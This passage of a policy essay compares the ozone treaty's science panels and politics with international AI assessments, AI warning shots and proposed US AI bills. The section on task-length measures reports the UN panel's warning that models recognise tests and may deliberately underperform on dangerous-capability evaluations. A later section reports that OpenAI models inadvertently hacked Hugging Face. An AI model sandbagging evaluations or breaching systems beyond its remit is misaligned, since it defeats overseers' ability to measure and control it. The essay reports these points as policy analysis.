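| Kyoto limits, all parties | 12 | 325 | −313 |

The ozone figures are in 1985 dollars and the Kyoto figures in 1990 dollars, but this difference is small compared with the gap between the two treaties' figures. For its estimate, the EPA assumed that without controls more than five million Americans would die by 2165 of skin cancer caused by ozone loss, and that halving CFCs would reduce the number to 200,000.

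The case for the treaty also holds over a shorter period. Sunstein gives worldwide figures, based on a 1997 Canadian study, that go only to 2060 and include 333,500 skin cancer deaths avoided. Excluding health benefits, the savings in fisheries, farming and materials came to $459 billion, almost twice the cost of $235 billion.

According to EPA figures, the United States would have gained about 65 times what it spent even if no other country had acted. Sunstein concludes that ozone was not a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each country does best by continuing to pollute whatever the others do, even though all would be better off if they all stopped. But Barrett's *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (2000) lists the ozone layer among the problems that do resemble one.

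The disagreement is smaller than it seems, because countries had different incentives, which changed over time. EPA expected an ozone loss of 15.7 per cent by 2050 without controls and 10.4 per cent if the United States acted alone. By 2100, it expected American action alone to reduce the loss only from 50 per cent to 49, while the treaty would hold it to 1.2 per cent. The treaty was so valuable to Americans because developing countries were using more CFCs, but those countries had less reason to act. They wanted more refrigeration, and many had mostly dark-skinned populations, who face a lower risk of skin cancer.

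Barrett asks how a treaty can change such incentives when no court can force a government to join or obey it. The Protocol's trade restrictions made staying out costly once enough other countries had joined. Barrett says in Policy Exchange's *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty* (2009) that members never had to impose the restrictions, because other governments believed they would. The payments added in 1990 then ensured that developing countries would not lose by joining. Legal Planet's *Climate Change, Ozone Depletion, and the New York Times* (2019) notes that rich countries could afford those payments largely because substitutes kept the cost of phasing out CFCs far below the benefits.

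National payoffs leave several things unexplained. If the United States stood to gain so much by acting alone, it should have extended its controls soon after 1978. The Protocol's limits were based on 1986 levels, which already reflected the earlier ban on CFC spray cans, so Sunstein cannot be right that the country had "essentially complied" before the Protocol existed. Western Europeans had as much reason as Americans to fear skin cancer, yet their governments resisted controls, most likely because CFC producers had more influence over them. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Sunstein and the Political Economy of Climate Policy*, a commenter on Sunstein's paper argues more generally that totals for a whole country are a poor guide to what its politicians will do.

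The order of events also counts against Sunstein's explanation. The State Department adopted its 95 per cent target six months before the White House economists produced their cost-benefit estimate, so the estimate can only have helped to defend the policy. *Ozone Histories of Convenience* (Grundmann 2012), a reply to Sunstein, argues that cost-benefit analysis did not cause the American push for a strong treaty. It credits a coalition of scientists and officials who prevailed despite long resistance from the White House.

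Grundmann's alternative also has a problem with dates. He says the Community gave up its resistance after West Germany's Green party first won seats in parliament, but that happened in 1983, and the Community was still opposing an aerosol ban in Vienna in 1985.

### A weak treaty that governments could tighten

The policy scholar Edward Parson, in *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), puts more weight on how governments organised expert advice and revised the treaty. In his account, the joint assessment of 1986 gave negotiators an authoritative statement of the risk, and the technology panels later showed them how quickly each use of CFCs could end. But in a passage that Sunstein quotes, Parson gives most of the credit for the 50 per cent cut to a group of activist American officials who took an extreme position and held it for months against growing opposition.

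Parson's emphasis on revision fits the later history best. The procedures that let the parties move quickly to a phase-out later let them tighten the limits on HCFCs, when few people outside the industry were paying attention. The procedures could not guarantee quick agreement, as the slow talks before Kigali showed.

Benedick recalls a senator calling the 1987 treaty the most significant international environmental agreement in history. Joseph Farman, who had led the team that discovered the ozone hole, called it a very poor return on ten years of talks in *Unfinished business of ozone protection* (2007), a BBC essay for the treaty's twentieth anniversary. The agreed limits would only have slowed the build-up of chlorine and bromine, and sales of CFCs and halons had reached record levels by the time the treaty took effect. Farman thought the weak measures made sense only as a "pre-emptive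 move" to protect the negotiators' credibility and give industry time to reorganise. He considered the regular reviews the most important part of the treaty.

Farman was right that the first limits were too weak. His account of the motive is less convincing. The United States had asked for cuts of up to 95 per cent and DuPont wanted none, so a 50 per cent cut looks like a compromise. His suspicion better fits the treatment of HCFCs, which governments left without binding limits in London. He points out that 13 groups of companies made about three quarters of the world's CFCs, and says they were happy to close old factories if they had time to profit from the replacements.

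Different explanations therefore fit different stages. American officials and companies wanted a treaty in 1987 mainly because the likely alternative was regulation that applied only in the United States, and the expected health benefits made a treaty easier to defend. The United States asked for such deep cuts because of officials who trusted the science. The move to a complete phase-out depended on the 1988 findings, the new substitutes and a treaty that governments could revise quickly.

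### If scientists had found the hole five years later

We can only guess what would have happened if nobody had noticed the ozone hole until May 1990. Such a long delay was also unlikely, because Japanese and NASA scientists had already seen very low readings before the British paper came out. If Farman's group had not published, someone else would probably have done so within a year or two.

Even without the ozone hole, governments would probably have signed some kind of protocol in 1987 or soon afterwards. The Vienna conference had already asked for one, environmentalists had sued EPA to make it regulate, and DuPont's scientists had based their advice mainly on the renewed growth of CFC production. But the limits might well have been weaker. The European Community had at first wanted only a freeze, and the Americans would have found it harder to argue that the mild forecasts could be badly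 wrong.

The delay would probably have mattered more after the treaty. NASA would have had no reason to fly aircraft into the Antarctic stratosphere in 1987, and the Ozone Trends Panel might have started later or had much less to report. Ground stations would eventually have detected the losses over the Northern Hemisphere, but DuPont might not have left the CFC business in 1988, and the London phase-out might have come later.

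If the phase-out had also slipped by five years, the amount of CFC-12 in the atmosphere would have risen from 8 million tonnes to almost 9.6 million, or by about a fifth, assuming emissions of 400,000 tonnes a year as in the earlier worked example. On this reading, the ozone hole affected the speed and depth of the cuts more than whether governments reached a first agreement.

### Why the same model did not produce controls on carbon dioxide

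In November 1988 UNEP and WMO founded the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) to review climate research for governments. They modelled it on the ozone assessments, and Watson played a leading part. By 2000 most governments accepted the IPCC's main findings, but they had agreed to nothing like the CFC phase-out. Under the Kyoto Protocol, industrialised countries were to cut their greenhouse gas emissions by about 5 per cent from 1990 levels, while developing countries had no limits. The US Senate had already voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy.

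Grundmann thinks the founders of the IPCC drew the wrong lesson from ozone, which was that governments would act once scientists agreed. In his view, the effort to preserve a consensus discouraged climate scientists from campaigning as Rowland had done. After James Hansen of NASA told the Senate in the summer of 1988 that human activity was warming the climate, many colleagues criticised him, and scientists largely stopped advocating so openly. Opponents of controls kept appearing in the American media, where scientists responded with cautious summaries instead of equally determined advocacy. As an example of that caution, Grundmann cites a 1999 email telling IPCC authors to answer press questions about a leaked draft with "no comment".

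He calls this lesson speculative, and his own figures give it limited support. In 2001 only 33 per cent of Americans told Gallup that they worried a great deal about global warming, compared with 51 per cent who had said so about ozone in 1989. But around the time of the Kyoto conference, *The New York Times* carried 53 articles on the greenhouse effect, about as many as the *Financial Times* (55) and Germany's *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* (50), and the United States still did not ratify the Kyoto Protocol. Public pressure was much stronger by 2019, when millions of people joined climate strikes, but countries still choose their own targets under the Paris Agreement.

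The usual reply to Grundmann is that cutting carbon dioxide costs far more than cutting CFCs. By the estimates Sunstein uses, Kyoto would have cost Americans about 15 times as much as the Montreal Protocol and brought them less than a hundredth of the benefit. The largest emitters also had relatively little to lose from warming. Nordhaus and Boyer expected 2.5°C of warming to cause damage worth 0.45 per cent of national income in the United States and 0.22 per cent in China, compared with almost 5 per cent in India. The largest user of CFCs, by contrast, was one of the countries most at risk from ozone loss.

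Part of that contrast comes from the design of the Kyoto Protocol. Nordhaus and Boyer expected it to reduce warming by only 0.03°C by 2100, because its cuts were small and covered only some countries. Sunstein believes that a better treaty would benefit the world. Estimates of climate damage vary widely. The British government's Stern Review of 2006 put the total loss at 5 to 20 per cent of world output. Responding to a later version of Sunstein's article, Daniel Magraw objected that cost-benefit analysis was unreliable and that the comparison with ozone understated important differences between the two problems.

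In 2002 Grundmann answered the argument about cost by pointing out that CFC producers had also said for years that they had no affordable alternatives, then found them once governments forced them to. Six months before the Montreal Protocol, Lang thought a cut of only 10 to 20 per cent was feasible over the next decade. Grundmann added that replacing a technology used throughout the economy opens opportunities for new companies as well as provoking opposition from old ones. The steep fall in the price of solar power since then partly supports him. But he admitted that the energy business had no dominant producer like DuPont whose change of position others would follow. By 2012 he also accepted that climate policy had no prospect of substitutes arriving as quickly as those for CFCs.

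Florian Jehn, in a 2026 essay on the ozone treaty, also points out that chemical producers sold many other products, whereas a fossil fuel company has almost nothing else to sell. Trade restrictions are also harder to apply to fossil fuel emissions. Customs officers can identify a refrigerator that contains CFCs, but almost every product takes energy to make, and two identical products may have caused very different emissions.

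HFCs allow a more direct comparison with carbon dioxide because both are greenhouse gases. The Kyoto Protocol covered them together and, according to Policy Exchange, did very little to limit HFCs. In 2009 Barrett proposed in Policy Exchange that governments should control HFCs separately, through the Montreal Protocol or a new treaty like it. Governments amended the Montreal Protocol to do this in Kigali in 2016, without a public campaign like the one against spray cans. A few companies made HFCs and had replacements to sell, and the treaty already had expert panels and a fund to pay for the change. Carbon dioxide comes from millions of sources, and many of the companies responsible for it had no comparable replacements to sell.

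## Scientific panels on AI compared with the ozone assessments

Governments have set up two international assessments of AI. The International AI Safety Report grew out of Britain's November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, and the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Like Watson's single ozone assessment, both review existing research for governments. But Watson's assessment informed treaty talks that had already begun, while the AI assessments have no such talks to inform.

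### Who writes the two assessments

The UK government commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair the Safety Report. The first edition came out in January 2025 and the second (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) in February 2026. More than 30 people write the report, which concentrates on risks from the most capable general-purpose models. About 30 governments, the EU, the OECD and the UN each nominate someone to an advisory panel, whose members comment on drafts but do not approve them. The writers decide what goes in and make no specific policy recommendations, and Bengio has final responsibility for the report.

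The 2026 edition lists 29 countries with a nominee on the advisory panel. They include China but not the United States, although OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, all based in the US, were among the companies that reviewed the text.

The UN panel has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity. Secretary-General António Guterres recommended them, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 for three years. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports more than 2,600 candidates.

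Such appointments often pass without a vote, but the United States asked for one. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records 117 votes in favour, two against (the United States and Paraguay) and two abstentions (Tunisia and Ukraine). The American representative called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian nominee's links with state institutions. WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that Russia, China and America's European and Asian allies voted in favour. The 40 members still include two from the United States, as well as two from China.

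The panel first met on 3 March 2026 and published a preliminary report on 1 July. The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance opened in Geneva on 6 July. *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Finlay, 2026) reports that 170 countries attended the two-day meeting, along with companies and civil society groups. The panel's next annual report is due before the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

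Governments do not approve the UN panel's text either. In its preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) describes the contents as a "broad consensus" and adds that no member has to endorse every point. Its mandate is to be relevant to policy without prescribing it, which is difficult. For example, the members write that companies need legal incentives to develop safer systems, and that a UN platform is a promising place for developers, governments and scientists to talk. The panel cannot cover military AI, because its founding resolution excludes it. The Montreal Protocol did not exclude military uses, and the American military's solvents were among its hardest cases.

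### Four functions of the ozone panels

The ozone panels did four things that helped governments agree on limits and later tighten them.

| Function | Ozone | International panels on AI | National institutes and other evaluators of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agreed statement of the science | The joint assessment published in 1986 | Two overlapping assessments | Test results that the assessments use |
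| A measured quantity that policy can target | Chlorine and bromine in the stratosphere | None | Measurements of what models can do |
| Forecasts under alternative controls | Chlorine levels for each phase-out schedule | Scenarios for AI progress, but not for different rules | No shared models |
| Technical advice on what industry can do | TEAP | None | Tests of some models and safeguards; technical standards |

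AI comes closest to the ozone model on the first function. The two assessments agree that AI capabilities are growing faster than the means to test and control them, and that pre-release tests are becoming less reliable. They also divide the subject, because Bengio's team narrowed its scope in 2026, partly to avoid repeating the UN panel's work.

The agreement between the UN panel and the Safety Report is weaker evidence than it looks, because they share contributors and sources. Bengio co-chairs the UN panel with the journalist Maria Ressa. Two other panel members, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers to the Safety Report. The UN panel also cites that report for several of its main claims.

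The UN panel's bigger weakness is political. The European Commission helped sponsor the 1986 ozone assessment even while it was resisting American proposals. On AI, the reluctant government is the United States, which refused its support in advance by voting against the panel. Institutions based there produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, against 35 in China and 13 in the rest of the world. An American official who dislikes one of the panel's findings can already cite that vote.

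### Why task length is not like chlorine

The best-known candidate for a measured quantity is the "time horizon" calculated by METR, an American organisation that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that time horizons on its largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. The best public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks.

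This is a useful measure of progress, and the UN panel plots METR's earlier results in its preliminary report. But a government could not use it as negotiators used chlorine. Scientists could put a number, though an uncertain one, on each step linking chlorine to its causes and to the harm it did. A tonne of CFC-12 added a known amount of chlorine whoever released it, so they could calculate how a limit on production would affect chlorine levels. They could also estimate how much ozone the chlorine would destroy, and EPA could estimate how many more people would then die of skin cancer.

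Nobody has comparable numbers for time horizons. If a model's horizon doubles from 13 hours to 26, no accepted formula gives the added risk of a serious cyberattack or of people losing control of an AI system. The same skill can also prevent harm. The UN panel reports that the makers of the Firefox browser used to fix 20 to 30 security flaws a month, and fixed 423 in April 2026 with the help of advanced models. An attacker could have used those models to look for the same flaws and exploit them.

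Chlorine from every country also mixes into one shared total. A time horizon describes a single model, and horizons cannot be added across models. The harm a model does depends on who uses it, for what purpose and against what defences.

The result also depends on the tester's choices. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) could reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour. METR's figure of 27 hours is for newer models, different tasks and a success rate of only 50%. Both figures can be right, but a treaty would have to specify which one to use.

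Models also increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. The UN panel warns that a model could then deliberately do badly on tests for dangerous abilities, either on instruction or on its own. Air samples don't have this weakness, and scientists can take them without a manufacturer's help, which is how they detected the illegal CFC-11 from eastern China. Evaluators need the developer's cooperation to test an unreleased model, and the panel says government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share.

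Computing power might make a better target for rules because inspectors can count chips, which makes it more like CFC production than chlorine in the air. In 2025, the United States had 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters and China had 15 per cent, so a few governments could regulate most of it. But Bengio and colleagues found that developers increasingly improve models with techniques applied after initial training. A limit on the computing power used in initial training would therefore become a less reliable way to restrain capabilities, and computing power would still be only an indirect measure of harm.

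### Forecasts and technical advice

By 1991 scientists could tell governments how much chlorine would remain in the atmosphere under each phase-out date. Bengio and colleagues can offer only scenarios for AI progress up to 2030, which draw on work by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute. Progress could slow, continue at its recent pace, or accelerate sharply if AI begins to speed up AI research. The scenarios describe what AI may become able to do, but they do not estimate how much damage a particular rule, such as compulsory testing before release, would prevent.

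Such a comparison would need evidence about which rules work. The UN panel counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, including laws, technical standards and company pledges, but found that few organisations measure the effects of these instruments. The panel says it cannot yet draw confident conclusions about those effects.

Experts also disagree about consequences even when they assume the same course of AI progress. The panel describes a large exercise in which economists, AI researchers, policy specialists and experienced forecasters estimated how AI would affect American productivity under different scenarios for that progress. Most of the disagreement was about how labour markets would absorb AI within each scenario, and differences between scenarios mattered much less. Agreement on how fast AI will advance would therefore leave most of the argument unsettled, at least on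 the economy. By contrast, the ozone models' results were close enough by 1987 that negotiators could argue about emissions rather than the models.

AI also has no equivalent of TEAP, the ozone treaty's panel of engineers. Such a body could work out how long a thorough test for hacking ability takes, what it costs and whether a small developer could afford it. It could also judge which safeguards remain effective after a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. The UN panel believes that developers can do almost nothing to prevent misuse of a model once its weights are public.

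Britain's AI Security Institute does some of this work by testing models and studying safeguards. METR and other private evaluators do similar work, and international standards bodies write technical rules for AI. But the UN panel calls the institutions for independent assessment "embryonic". Twelve companies published or updated plans for managing severe risks in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues. The companies mostly set their own danger thresholds, and the UN panel notes that nobody outside verifies them in a standard way.

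A technical panel for AI would need engineers from these companies, because they know the systems best. The governments that created the UN panel wanted to keep the industry at a distance, but four of its 40 members work mainly for large American technology firms, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. TEAP handled conflicts of interest by putting people with opposing commercial interests on the same committee. Banks and hospitals that buy AI systems might provide a similar check on developers. But they would be at a disadvantage compared with the electronics companies that had tried new solvents in their own factories, because most buyers cannot see how a model works or run it without its safeguards.

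### How close the panel should be to governments

The negotiators who set up the UN panel disagreed about how independent it should be. Tony Oweke, who wrote the Council on Foreign Relations article, had represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI. He recalls that the bloc wanted governments to give the panel some administrative guidance and to have a larger role in nominating experts. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence over the panel.

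Supporters of closer ties between scientific panels and governments point to the IPCC, which assesses climate change, and IPBES, its counterpart for biodiversity. In both, governments help choose the questions, comment on drafts and approve the summaries, while scientists keep control of the evidence. A government that has approved a summary cannot easily disown it later. Oweke argues that panels cut off from governments risk producing findings that policymakers ignore.

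The main objections are political pressure and delay. The IPCC takes six to seven years to complete each round of reports, and governments have found it increasingly hard to agree on the wording. If AI time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would double about 20 times in six years. Even a yearly report can be too slow. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* why they issued an update between the first two editions of the Safety Report. A second update followed in November 2025. The UN panel can publish short briefs between its annual reports, and issued the first in September 2026. Oweke notes that these briefs receive less scientific scrutiny.

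The founding resolution left the panel's working methods vague, so its members have had to settle many of them. Britain's representative asked them to publish how they would use evidence and handle disagreements. Doing so would ease some of the concern about accountability without giving governments a veto over the text.

The ozone treaty's regular reviews obliged governments to use the panels' reports without giving them control over the text, which suggests a better solution than government approval of the wording. The AI panel is also independent, but governments have no comparable obligation to use its work. Finlay and her co-author, the Costa Rican minister Paula Bogantes Zamora, complain that scientists and diplomats work separately, and they want a formal channel from the panel into the Dialogue before May 2027. In November the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the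 IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) also proposed that the panel's work guide preparations for that meeting.

A formal channel would help only if governments had something to decide, and the Dialogue has no limits for them to tighten. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that on 23 November, at a summit in Barbados, Guterres urged countries to develop a framework within a year for managing AI risks, including independent ways to evaluate powerful systems.

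### Evidence that may come too late

Both assessments describe an "evidence dilemma". Bengio and colleagues explain that governments may lock in ineffective rules if they act too early, but may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive evidence. The UN panel stresses the second danger more, and warns that by the time the evidence exists, it may be too late to make the decisions that matter.

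Ozone negotiators faced a similar dilemma, but they could estimate the harm from waiting. The estimate that the European Commission relied on in 1980 proved far too low, but other scientists could check and replace it. No panel can yet make such an estimate for AI. Evidence about AI also goes out of date faster. The UN panel cites tests in which AI agents beat human researchers on tasks of up to two hours, but cautions that models have improved since and that the results are only a minimum.

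When the panel published its preliminary report, Guterres declared, "The science is here", and told governments not to wait (UN News, 2026). The evidence does show that capabilities are growing and safeguards are weak, but the panel says the evidence is thin on which rules would reduce the danger and by how much.

More research will not settle how much evidence governments should require before they act. The US Congress decided this for ozone in 1977, when it let the EPA act without proof of harm. Legislators could adopt a similar standard for AI, but the panel's mandate does not allow it to tell them to do so.

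## Whether one alarming discovery could bring controls on AI

Many people who want controls on AI doubt that expert reports will persuade governments to adopt them, but expect that a "warning shot" will. A warning shot is an event short of catastrophe that makes a larger future danger credible. The gravest risks from AI can sound like science fiction, so politicians put off dealing with them. After a frightening event, these advocates argue, voters will demand action and rival governments will see that they share a danger. They often cite the ozone hole as a precedent.

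The discovery of the ozone hole probably made the cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals faster and deeper, but a first treaty was likely without it. The ozone record therefore supports only the weaker hope that an alarming discovery could speed up and strengthen controls on AI that were already likely.

AI has arguably had one event of this kind already. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and it gained 100 million users in two months. Thousands of people signed open letters about the risks, several governments set up AI safety institutes, and Britain held its summit at Bletchley Park, which produced only a non-binding declaration.

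### What earlier crises produced

On 28 March 1979 the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. Hardly any radiation escaped, but about 140,000 people left their homes. The United States tightened its rules on operator training and emergency planning, and nuclear companies founded an institute to inspect their plants. Foreign governments studied the accident and changed some of their procedures. They did not press for a treaty, because the accident had harmed no other country and American regulators could correct the faults themselves.

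The explosion at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986 spread radioactive material across much of Europe. Workers at a Swedish power station detected it two days later, before the Soviet Union had admitted the accident. The International Atomic Energy Agency already had members from both Cold War blocs and employed nuclear specialists and people who could draft treaties. Within five months governments had agreed two binding conventions, one on warning other countries of an accident and one on providing help. Neither convention set standards for building or running a reactor, so they required much less of governments than the Montreal Protocol did.

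COVID-19 did far more harm than the ozone hole but produced weaker rules. Governments argued about where the virus had come from, and rich countries got a disproportionate share of the vaccines. The World Health Organization's members adopted a Pandemic Agreement in 2025 after more than three years of talks, but no body has direct authority to enforce it and the United States has stayed out.

Comparing these cases with the ozone treaty suggests five conditions that help a crisis lead to an international agreement:

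- an existing institution can bring governments together and draft a text;
- people can tell what caused the harm;
- the harm crosses borders;
- the main governments have political reasons to cooperate;
- a workable solution is available.

The conditions are only a rough guide, because they come from a handful of famous cases with known outcomes, and nobody can say how many conditions must hold. When governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, industry could replace CFCs in only some uses. Some accounts written for an AI audience overstate how much was ready when the hole appeared, treating ozone as a case where nearly everything was in place, including profitable substitutes at DuPont.

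### Why people may ignore a warning

An event serves as a warning only if people draw a conclusion from it. Suppose an AI system running equipment in several hospitals caused patients to die. One hospital might blame a power failure and another a faulty software update, and their lawyers would have reasons to prefer some explanations to others. By the time investigators found the common cause, much of the public might have lost interest. Critics of the hope that such an event would bring controls therefore argue that campaigners must explain the danger beforehand, which they would have to do even if no warning ever came.

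An event that hurt nobody is even easier to dismiss. The developer can call it a minor fault and fix it, and after several such fixes the next incident looks routine. Similarly, some people regard the near misses of the Cold War as narrow escapes, while others regard them as proof that nuclear war was never close.

Americans drew different conclusions from the AI incidents of summer 2026. In July, OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI later said it could have reacted sooner, and that this and other breaches led some technology and government leaders to renew their calls for curbs. On 16 September, a coalition wrote to senators that the summer's incidents and whistleblower accounts should have made the "catastrophic and plausibly existential risks" clear, and demanded binding federal standards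 (letter published by the campaign group ARI, 2026). *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that President Trump has acknowledged some risks from AI but called warnings of existential danger a "HOAX".

Sceptics could dismiss an alarming AI incident, as they could the ozone hole until researchers flew instruments into it and established the cause. Outsiders cannot investigate an AI incident as freely, because the developer usually holds the records. The developer also has a commercial reason to present the incident as an isolated fault.

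An alarming discovery about AI can also speed up rivalry between governments. The ozone hole gave nobody a reason to make more CFCs, because no government could use it against an enemy. But an AI system that can break into a bank's computers is useful to an intelligence agency. A government that learns of such a system may restrict it, or may try to build a better one before its rivals do.

### Drafting agreements before a crisis

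Chatham House, a London institute that studies international affairs, accepts that a crisis would not guarantee controls on AI but thinks governments can make them more likely by preparing. It bases this on three crises outside AI, including the financial crash of 2007–08 and the COVID-19 pandemic. After the crash, governments tightened banking rules around the world, largely through central banks, finance ministries and the G20, which all existed already. During the pandemic, governments mostly improvised, and the World Health Organization could not enforce its advice.

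The third case, the WannaCry attack of May 2017, is the closest to AI. WannaCry was malicious software that locked people's files for ransom. Within a day it infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries, and it cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. Britain reorganised its response to cyberattacks afterwards, but almost no international rules followed. According to Chatham House, this was because no institution had jurisdiction or a procedure ready to use.

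Chatham House mainly proposes that governments draft "off-the-shelf" agreements now, while there is little pressure. Negotiators would settle the scope, main obligations, technical language and general approach to compliance. They could leave the hardest questions, such as who pays and how much sovereignty each country gives up, until governments want to bring the agreement into force. The text would be in separate parts so that governments could choose those that fitted the crisis. Governments could also agree "red lines" in advance, so that if someone used AI to design a biological weapon, for example, countries would have to start reporting threats to one another.

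Some preparations would not need a treaty. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, could extend its crisis arrangements to market shocks caused by AI. National AI safety institutes could form joint teams to investigate incidents, so outsiders would rely less on the developer's account.

Chatham House cites the Kigali Amendment on HFCs as its example of a draft that was ready before there was political support for it, but governments then took seven years to adopt an amendment. The original ozone talks support the proposal better, because negotiators already had draft limits to debate and a date to aim for when the ozone hole became public knowledge.

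A draft on AI would be harder to prepare, because negotiators have no agreed quantity to limit and a text that names particular abilities or tests could soon be out of date. Advance drafting seems most promising for duties that do not depend on these details, such as reporting serious incidents and letting investigators see the records. Governments agreed to duties of this kind within months of the Chernobyl accident.

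### Two alarms in late 2026

In their joint statement of 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed that unreleased models had helped their researchers find flaws in several cryptographic methods on which internet security depends. These flaws come from the underlying mathematics, so they existed before anyone found them. The companies said that the public faced no immediate threat and that the flaws do not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which use different mathematics and are designed to resist quantum computers. They had told the American government and are withholding their methods.

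The public had already had a confusing week. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) recounts that on Monday Anthropic announced a separate, theoretical attack on post-quantum standards, which independent cryptographers judged impractical. On Wednesday the National Security Agency (NSA), backed by eight technology companies, called for encryption upgrades to be sped up immediately. The same day, it joined two other government bodies in denying any "immediate and widespread threat". Bitcoin plunged, cybersecurity shares soared, and even specialists struggled to tell how serious the problem was.

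The other alarm was a rise in cyberattacks. On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were combining cheap open models, or illegally resold access to other models, with software meant for testing an organisation's own defences. The agency stressed that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new. Its chief executive had already warned on 3 November of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents within months (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

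The table compares both alarms with the ozone hole as it stood when governments signed the Montreal Protocol. The ratings are judgements about whether each event could lead to international controls on AI.

| Condition | Ozone hole, 1985–1987 | Cryptographic weaknesses | AI-assisted cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing institution | Met: UNEP was already preparing a protocol | Partly: standards bodies can replace encryption, but none can limit AI | Partly: cyber agencies cooperate, but none can limit AI |
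| Clear cause | Partly: scientists suspected chlorine but had not announced proof | Partly: the companies know what they found, but outsiders cannot check it | Partly: AI helped, but people chose the targets and used old weaknesses |
| Harm across borders | Partly: all countries share the ozone layer, but the hole was over Antarctica | Partly: every country relies on encryption, but nobody has reported harm | Met: attackers can reach organisations in any country |
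| Aligned politics | Partly: the United States wanted deep cuts and the European Community resisted | Not met: American officials want cooperation on security and also want to keep their lead in AI | Partly: Britain wants an agreement, but the United States has preferred voluntary commitments |
| Available solution | Partly: substitutes were on sale for spray cans | Met for encryption, but not for AI | Met for computer security, but not for AI |

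The ozone hole itself fully met only one of the five conditions, so a low score does not rule out a treaty. The last row matters most. Governments could replace the CFCs that were causing the damage, whereas the solutions available in 2026 protect the targets without restricting AI development. A bank can adopt the new encryption standards and repair its old software, and a government can require it to do so, without anyone restricting an AI model.

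Both events are therefore weak arguments for controls on AI, though strong ones for better security. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought in July that there could be no better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the move to new standards was already under way. On that view, finding flaws early makes the internet safer. The two companies use a similar argument against slowing their research, and add that laboratories outside the United States can do it too.

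The pace of change is a better argument for controls. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on a proposed signature scheme and a reduced version of a common cipher. Neither attack endangered any system in use. By December the weaknesses were in cryptography that people rely on every day. If AI keeps improving at this rate, it may find a flaw in cryptography that has no replacement ready. But officials can more easily put off acting on a forecast like this than on a visible loss.

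Secrecy weakens the warning further. The companies have good reason to keep the cryptographic flaws private, since publishing them would help attackers. But this means the public can't see the evidence for itself, as it could with the ozone loss on NASA's maps, and has to trust companies and agencies that also say there is no cause for alarm.

### The political response

By early December, members of the US Congress had put forward three serious proposals to regulate the most advanced AI models, but none is law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet* that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

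| Proposal | Sponsors | Who would test models | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Representative Lori Trahan | Independent organisations | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Independent organisations | Government approval before a model's release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators inside the companies | Compliance with government safety standards, and liability for harm to third parties from a model's unintended actions |

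The SAFE AI Act comes closest to the ozone treaty's limits. It would let a federal testing centre limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities or what goes into building them. It is the only one of the three with a Republican backer, Maloy. The Commerce Secretary could almost immediately issue emergency orders to halt a model, but most of the other measures would not take effect for 18 months.

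This work began before the autumn's events. Trahan and a Republican colleague, Jay Obernolte, had published a draft by early June, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Obernolte introduced the original FRONTIER Act on 23 July with Trahan as a co-sponsor (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)). The two newest proposals appeared in the same week as the encryption warnings, but their sponsors had almost certainly drafted them earlier. Their main provisions concern testing, approval and liability.

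The terms became stricter over those months. The June draft would have overridden state laws on AI for three years, whereas none of the December proposals would override stronger state laws. The summer's incidents may have contributed, since the coalition that wrote to the Senate in September cited them and asked that stronger state laws be left in place. Party politics could also explain the change, since Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill and Democrats expect to control Congress from January.

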